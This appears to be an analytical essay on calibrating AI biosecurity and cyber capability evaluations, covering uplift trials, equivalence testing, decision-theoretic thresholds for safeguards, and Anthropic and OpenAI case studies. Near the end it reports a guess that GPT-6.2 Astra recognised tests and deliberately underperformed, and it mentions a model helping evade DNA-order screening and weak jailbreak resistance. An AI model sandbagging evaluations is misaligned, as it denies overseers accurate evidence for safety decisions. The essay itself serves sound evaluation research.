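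The relation may not be a straight line either. SecureBio notes that coding agents suddenly became popular once they were good enough for many real tasks, and that it may be impossible to predict where a similar jump would come in biology. Because the newest model is usually the most capable, evaluators have to extend the line beyond the models they have tried. The prediction interval accounts for error in the line's slope, but it assumes that the line is straight.

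When models reach full marks, evaluators need a harder benchmark. They can link it to the old one by running both on some of the same models, but every link adds error.

Active Site expects users to become more skilled with AI, which could raise uplift even if the models stayed the same. A formula based on novices may also be wrong for trained biologists. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors made a similar mistake with the heart drug trial by applying its findings to kinds of heart disease it had not studied.

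Even pairing a score with a trial result can be difficult. Participants in the Active Site trial could switch between models, and the models available to them changed during the trial, so no single model's benchmark score corresponds to the result.

Differences in method also make scores harder to compare. In the list compiled by Vaccaro and colleagues, Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives an uplift of 2.1 for drafting plans to acquire bioweapons, while its report on the next generation of models gives 1.5 for the same model. NTI (2026), a security organisation that has set up an international working group on biological tests, warns that different methods can make findings about the same model look inconsistent. Calibrating the scores would require using the same procedure in every round.

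Each new trial tests the formula, because its result should fall inside the predicted interval. But when the interval runs from 0.8 to 3.5, almost any plausible result will pass, and the formula could be badly wrong for years before a trial result fell outside the interval.

### Showing that an effect is small

A trial that finds no significant uplift may have been too small. SecureBio worries that readers will take such a result to mean "no risk" rather than "this design can't see the risk". Research on surrogates has the same weakness. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint*, a multiple sclerosis study, describes a common version of Prentice's test in which the treatment's effect on the outcome must become statistically insignificant after researchers adjust for the surrogate. This test is easier to pass in a smaller study.

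Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing instead. Researchers first choose bounds within which an effect would be too small to matter. They then run two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the effect is at or above the upper bound and one that it is at or below the lower bound. If they can reject both hypotheses at the 5% level, they have evidence that the effect lies between the bounds. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between them. For safety only the upper bound matters, because making attackers less successful is not a safety concern.

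Hong and colleagues did not set such a bound, but their result can illustrate the method. The 95% interval for their main outcome had an upper limit of 2.62, and the corresponding 90% interval has an upper limit of about 2.2. The trial would therefore have passed a test with a bound of 5 or 3 and failed one with a bound of 2. This is much more informative than "no significant difference", which is true whichever of these bounds is used.

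The choice of bound is a judgement about safety, and a ratio can make a large effect look acceptable. If 6.6% of people succeed unaided, a model that raised the rate to 30% would have an uplift of about 4.5, within a bound of 5. In his post for METR, Righetti gives a rise of 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find. From 6.6%, that rise would be an uplift of only about 3.3.

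Researchers must also decide how large a trial to run. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, so a trial should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter for safety. For the same reason, they advise against strict corrections for testing several outcomes, since these corrections can hide real effects. Even a trial large enough to detect an uplift may be too small to rule it out.

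| Uplift | People per group for a 95% chance of detecting it if it is real | People per group for a 95% chance of excluding it if there is no uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | About 50 | 120 to 160 |
| 2 | About 440 | 640 to 690 |
| 1.5 | About 1,500 | About 1,900 |

These figures assume a 6.6% success rate without AI and a one-sided test at the 5% level, and the ranges reflect different approximations. Ruling out a fivefold uplift requires more participants because, if AI doesn't help, very few people in either group finish. The ratio of two small counts is imprecise. A developer who wants to use a trial as evidence of safety should plan for the larger number.

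### Cost, speed and hazardous detail

Righetti's $1.9 million paid for a trial that could rule out a fivefold uplift but not a doubling. Most of the cost was fixed, so a trial several times as large needn't cost several times as much, but it would still be a major expense for a single point on the line relating test scores to real outcomes. Trials of trained people would be even harder to run. Righetti says that expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, and that success is harder to define when the work is new.

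A more basic problem is that a trial takes many weeks, while companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Righetti accepts that his schedule makes sense only if a developer can tighten safeguards after release and a few months of higher risk are tolerable. The schedule therefore can't protect anyone from a model whose weights the developer has already published. He wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good filters take months to develop.

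A finding of uplift is also likely to stay valid longer than a finding of no uplift. A reader commenting on SecureBio's essay pointed out that if one model gives uplift, a more capable successor presumably will too, so the remaining question is whether the safeguards work. A finding of no uplift may be out of date as soon as the next model appears, so developers would rely most heavily on the calibrated benchmark in that case.

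Secrecy makes the calibration harder to check. The more closely a test resembles a real attack, the more dangerous it is to publish its questions, and SecureBio accepts that only trusted auditors may be able to see the best tests. Publishing a list of the questions that best predict uplift would also reveal the steps where attackers most need help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI institutes keep secure registries of study plans and results, which would let independent experts review a calibration without making it public.

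The trials also have to avoid hazardous work. The virus in the Active Site trial can't replicate by itself, and Active Site says it is generally considered simpler to build than influenza. A benchmark calibrated against that trial would predict how much a model helps people make a harmless virus, but evaluators would still have to judge how much harder a dangerous one would be to make.

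## When a wrong score changes the decision

Trials that tie scores to real outcomes are slow and expensive, and a developer doesn't need one for every decision. An error in a score matters only if correcting it would change what the developer does. A small error at one point on the scale can lead to the wrong action, even though a much larger error elsewhere would not.

### How much evidence a release needs

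Suppose a developer has to choose whether to release a model as it is or with extra safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. The developer could miss a danger or restrict a harmless model. Kaur shows how the relative severity of two such mistakes determines the evidence a developer needs before it goes ahead.

Let L be the cost of missing a danger divided by the cost of needless caution. Releasing the model as it is makes sense only if

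P(dangerous) × L ≤ P(harmless) × 1.

The left side is the expected cost of releasing without safeguards and the right side is the expected cost of adding them, both in units of one needless use of safeguards. Rearranging gives posterior odds of danger of at most 1/L. The posterior odds are the prior odds, O, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so the test result must satisfy

likelihood ratio ≤ 1/(L × O).

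If the developer starts with a 10% probability of danger, O is 1/9, or about 0.11. With L = 100, the likelihood ratio must be 0.09 or lower to justify skipping the safeguards, so the result must be at least 11 times as likely from a harmless model as from a dangerous one. Such a result lowers the probability of danger to about 1% or less. Without a test, the developer should add the safeguards, because 10% is above that 1% threshold.

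On the invented question set from earlier, harmless models average 40 and dangerous ones 60, with a standard deviation of 8. A likelihood ratio of 0.09 corresponds to a score of about 42, so the developer should release a model without safeguards only if it scores 42 or less.

Suppose a software fault takes 10 points off one model's score, so that it gets 55 instead of 65. Correcting the error raises the probability of danger from 35% to 92%, but the developer adds safeguards either way. If the same fault gives another model 38 instead of 48, the correction raises the probability only from 0.3% to 5.6%, but it reverses the decision because 38 is below the cut-off and 48 is above it.

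The right cut-off depends on L, which is partly a value judgement.

| L | Likelihood ratio needed | Cut-off | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 50 | 10% | 11% |
| 100 | 0.09 | 42 | 1.3% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 35 | 0.09% | 74% |

Two people can agree on everything a test shows and still disagree about what to do. At a score of 45, someone who thinks L is 10 would release the model as it is, and someone who thinks L is 100 would add safeguards.

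### What a better test is worth

In decision theory, the value of information is the expected benefit of learning something before acting. It equals the expected loss from the best action without the information, minus the expected loss from the best action with it.

In the example with L = 100, releasing an untested model has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10, and adding safeguards has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The developer therefore adds safeguards. A perfect test would remove the loss of 0.9, so no test can be worth more than 0.9 to this decision.

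| Test | Cut-off used | Expected cost | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test, always add safeguards | none | 0.90 | 0 |
| Original test | 42 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Reads 15 low for every model, and the developer knows | 27 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Reads 15 low for every model, and the developer doesn't know | 42 | 3.69 | −2.79 |
| Unpredictable error with a standard deviation of 12 | 25 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
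| Reads 15 low for dangerous models only, and the developer knows | 12 | 0.90 | Almost 0 |
| Reads 15 low for dangerous models only, and the developer doesn't know | 42 | 4.03 | −3.13 |

A shared error that the developer doesn't know about makes the test much worse than no test, because the developer drops safeguards it would otherwise have kept. The biased test with a known error is worth about seven times as much as the unbiased test with an unpredictable error. If a fault lowers only the scores of dangerous models, a developer that discovers it can do little better than ignore the test.

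The value of further testing also depends on how close the developer is to changing its decision. After a score of 55 on the original test, there is a 65% chance that the safeguards are unnecessary, so even an infallible follow-up trial would save at most 65% of their cost on average. A trial that cost $1.9 million, as Active Site's did, would pay for itself only if the safeguards cost more than about $2.9 million. This calculation covers a single model, and a trial would be worth more if its result also helped evaluators interpret scores for later models.

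### Decisions that need more than one good cut-off

An evaluation that can only tell hypotheses apart can be enough for a single tripwire, meaning a score at which the developer takes one fixed action. The developer has to put the cut-off in the right place, but errors that don't move a score across it don't change the decision.

Each additional threshold adds another point where a wrong score can change the developer's decision. Suppose the developer would also withhold any model that is more likely to be dangerous than harmless, which adds a second cut-off at about 57. The developer would then release the model that scored 55 instead of 65, with safeguards, when it should withhold it. A test that works well near one threshold may also have a ceiling below the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of evaluations for the High and Critical levels of biological capability.

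Setting a safety margin requires knowing the distances between scores as well as their order. A developer who expects users to find better prompts and tools after release might add safeguards when a model is still 10 points short of the danger level. A ranking can't show whether the model is 10 points short or 2.

Weighing harm against the cost of safeguards requires actual success rates. Suppose 1,000 people a year use a model to try to break into small companies, each break-in costs $1 million, and safeguards that would undo the model's help cost $5 million. If the model raises the success rate from 1% to 2%, the safeguards prevent ten break-ins and are worth the money. If it raises the rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, the uplift is still 2, but the safeguards prevent only one break-in and cost more than they save.

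Comparing developers is easy when their models are tested in the same way under the same conditions, because a shared error cancels out, but much harder when each company designs its own tests. In its 2025 review, Epoch AI counted ten biological-risk evaluations for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. It found none published by xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Nobody outside the companies could tell how o4-mini would have done on Anthropic's trial of plans to acquire bioweapons, although Epoch AI considered it broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4.

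Independent testers can score different companies' models on a common scale. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives OpenAI's model about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, near the top alongside Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and far above the expert average of 21.6%. The models' scores exclude questions they refused to answer, so they compare what the models know rather than how much help an ordinary user would get. They also can't show whether either company set its thresholds correctly.

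To forecast when a model will cross a threshold, a developer needs to know how fast models are improving and how far they are from the threshold. If models gain 5 points every six months, the latest model scores 50 and danger begins at 60, the developer has a year. If every score is 5 points too low, the developer has only six months, even though the scores still rank the models correctly. Progress may also differ between tests. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 3 points higher on the virology test than GPT-6 Astra, which came out 11 weeks earlier. But the newer model did worse on two other tests, one of molecular biology and one of highly specialised knowledge, so a forecast would depend heavily on which test was used.

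### Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Anthropic added precautionary protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's stated reason, quoted by Epoch AI, was that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

Epoch AI thought that existing evaluations did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons, but also that Anthropic was "largely justified" in adding the protections. These conclusions are consistent under the cost rule. Weak evidence has a likelihood ratio near 1, so it barely changes the probability of danger, and the decision depends on the prior. With L = 100, safeguards become worthwhile at a probability of 1%. A developer that starts at 10% would still be far above that threshold after seeing the test results, while one that starts at 0.5% would see the same results and release the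 model without safeguards.

Epoch AI considered two reasons for starting with a low probability, the need for hands-on skill and for a well-equipped laboratory. It gave both some weight, but argued that virologists do not seem to rank physical skill much above other obstacles, and that quite a lot of people already have access to suitable laboratories. It concluded that the danger was hard to rule out.

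It also found that one of Anthropic's thresholds may have been impossible to reach. In the trial of plans to acquire bioweapons, people with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was a fivefold uplift, or a score of 125%. That score might have been possible, because Anthropic had not published the range of the scoring scale. But if the maximum was 100%, no model could have shown more than a fourfold uplift, however dangerous it was. The 2.5-fold uplift that Anthropic reported for Opus 4 would then correspond to a score of about 63%, halfway between 25% and the maximum.

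The Active Site trial later provided better evidence about models of that generation, including Opus 4. With the baseline estimated from both groups, its results favoured no uplift over a fivefold uplift by 39 to 1, but over a twofold uplift by only 2.6 to 1. In the worked example, dropping the safeguards requires 11 to 1. With these results in 2025 and a starting probability of danger of 10%, Anthropic could have dropped the safeguards if only a fivefold uplift counted as dangerous, but not if a twofold uplift did.

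### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" ratings

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, has two main capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI has rated models High without claiming proof. It defines High in biology as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. According to ConductAtlas, which records changes to companies' documents, OpenAI said it did not have "definitive evidence" that one of its 2025 models could do this, but had chosen a precautionary approach. A year later, OpenAI wrote that it was "treating" the three GPT-5.6 models as High in both biology and cybersecurity.

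A rating of this kind is enough to trigger safeguards. But an outsider can't tell from it whether OpenAI thinks the danger is 5% or 95% likely, so it is of little use for estimating expected harm or forecasting.

OpenAI's evidence about one model's cybersecurity capabilities went from doubtful to conclusive within a month. OpenAI classes a model as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. The company had judged that the GPT-5.6 models fell short because they could find flaws and pieces of an exploit but could not complete the whole job on their own.

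On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, its next model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework requires. SecurityBrief Asia quotes OpenAI as saying that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the company's evidence as preliminary. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that by then OpenAI had also paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The break-in at Hugging Face was a separate reason for that pause.

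OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that, after more tests, the company believed Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Campus Technology describes one result in which Astra found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to go from an ordinary account to full control of the machine. After a success like this, Astra's exact score on a hacking benchmark mattered much less.

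OpenAI had already taken many burdensome precautions while it was still unsure about Astra, so the later tests were probably most valuable because they might have cleared the model. A convincing negative result could have let OpenAI release Astra sooner and with fewer restrictions, but the result was positive, which gave the company a reason to keep the restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to offer the most advanced cybersecurity features only to a small group of testers.

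### The GPT-6.2 ratings

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. The system card, as quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates both models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. It rates only Astra High in self-improvement, meaning the ability to help develop AI systems.

Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026) reports an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine. The new Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts and Sol in 50.5%, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The older model was already rated Critical, OpenAI's highest level, so no increase could have changed the rating. OpenAI still tightened its default restrictions. A developer can respond to a score that crosses no formal threshold, but outsiders then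 can't check its response against a published rule.

In biology, evaluators disagreed about whether the new Astra had improved. According to Zvi, scores on OpenAI's High-level tests fell slightly, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. SecureBio found gains on some tests and losses on others. Zvi's best guess is that the model recognised some tests and deliberately underperformed on them. The disagreement makes little difference to the High rating, because OpenAI is unlikely to withdraw it from a model that far outscores experts on virology questions. It matters more for the Critical rating. Zvi doubts that the model qualifies for it but is not confident, and OpenAI says it has begun preparing for a model that does.

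Sequitur also tested how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could carry out alone. The model had to alter the DNA of three harmless organisms, operate instruments and recover from its own mistakes. The work would take several weeks in a real laboratory. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes the card's statement that there was no "indicative threshold for what would constitute concerning uplift". Without a threshold, the developer would not know how to respond to even a perfectly accurate score. The result could still be a useful baseline for later models.

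The self-improvement rating is more sensitive to error because the two models fell on opposite sides of the threshold. Zvi notes that they were very close on OpenAI's general index of capabilities, though they differed substantially on several other tests. For a model near the threshold, a moderate error in a few tests could change the rating and the precautions that follow from it. Before OpenAI expanded its internal use of Astra, it improved the isolation of its research systems and built a central monitor that can stop the model's tasks.

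SecureBio's most useful result concerned safeguards. One of its benchmarks tests whether a model will help someone evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With OpenAI's external filters switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every request. A version without any safeguards scored 69.8% on the same benchmark, 3 points below its predecessor, but the refusals needed fixing whichever of the two was more capable.

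### Setting the criteria before the test

If a test has no threshold, the developer can decide what a result means after seeing it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this by setting the criteria in advance. The researchers, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, specify who may take part, what kind of attack participants must plan, and what counts as uplift.

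Participants in the biology part must have passed at least one relevant college course but not completed a degree in the field. The attack must be meant to cause at least 100 casualties. The uplift must be "material", meaning both statistically significant and large enough to matter.

The study divides participants into three groups. The first plans an attack without the model on the first day and revises the plan with it on the second. The second group plans without the model, and the third plans with it from the start. Experts grade the plans without knowing which group produced them. The researchers measure generative uplift, the help the model gives in creating a plan, by comparing first-day plans made with and without it. They measure revisionist uplift, the help it gives in improving a plan, by comparing the first group's two versions. But no group revises its plans without the model,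 so the second comparison can't separate the model's help from improvements people might have made on the second day anyway.

Gupta and colleagues tested a model before its release and found that its instructions sometimes matched an expert's in quality, but they confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. A developer's choice of criterion could therefore change its decision even if every grade was accurate. If it acted on the quality of the instructions, it would restrict the model in more fields than if it acted only on confirmed uplift.

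The framework makes results easier to compare, but it doesn't settle how much evidence is enough. A significance test uses the same standard of proof whether a missed danger is ten times as bad as needless caution or a thousand times as bad. A developer with L = 100 shouldn't drop its safeguards because of a non-significant result for biological weapons, unless the study was large enough to make that result at least 11 times as likely from a harmless model as from a dangerous one. The experts' estimates of an attack's chance of success are also judgements, because they graded written plans that nobody attempted.

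### The case against acting on weak evidence

Precaution has drawbacks. According to Infobae, OpenAI acknowledged that the GPT-6.2 restrictions limit some legitimate research into software flaws, and that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. OpenAI had also warned, according to Axios, that the earlier model's safeguards might flag legitimate activity by mistake. In security, these mistakes can increase the danger, because a defender who can't use the model may leave a flaw for an attacker to find.

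This raises the loss from needless caution and so lowers L. If that loss is five times what the developer assumed, L falls from 100 to 20, and the likelihood ratio needed for release in the worked example rises from 0.09 to 0.45. A result only about twice as likely from a harmless model as from a dangerous one would then be enough for release. Ineffective safeguards also lower L. If filters would stop only a fifth of the harm, the benefit of adding them falls by a factor of five.

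Critics can also object that it may be impossible to rule danger out. With a 10% prior and L = 100, Kaur's formula for clean results requires about 480 prompts without a harmful answer at the earlier harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, and about 48,000 if the rates are a hundred times lower. Kaur argues that for sufficiently rare harms, evaluators should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. If no feasible result could persuade a developer to remove its safeguards, even a well-designed test of whether they are needed has no value.

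A precautionary rating may also lose its meaning if developers give it to every strong model, because customers and officials can no longer use it to identify the models that need special attention. Exceptions can weaken a rating too. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* reports that OpenAI restricted its most capable cybersecurity model to vetted teams because of the risk, then put models with comparable capabilities on general sale two weeks later. Infobae's account of tighter restrictions doesn't necessarily contradict this, since a model can have a dangerous skill and refuse to use it for most customers. But the public then depends on those refusals, and GPT-6.2 was initially worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to get around its rules. OpenAI made adjustments in response.

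The reply is that a false alarm still does much less harm than a missed danger. A developer can loosen a filter when better evidence arrives, and the customers it inconvenienced will have lost some time and money. Nobody can undo a pandemic or recall a model whose weights are already public. With L = 100, adding safeguards to 50 harmless models does half as much harm as missing one dangerous model, so a policy can be right even if most of its alarms are false.

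This reply supports cheap precautions much more strongly than expensive ones. If withholding a model costs 100 times as much as filtering its answers, L falls from 100 to 1, and the probability of danger needed to justify withholding rises from 1% to 50%. A developer that thinks the probability is 35% should add the filters and release the model.
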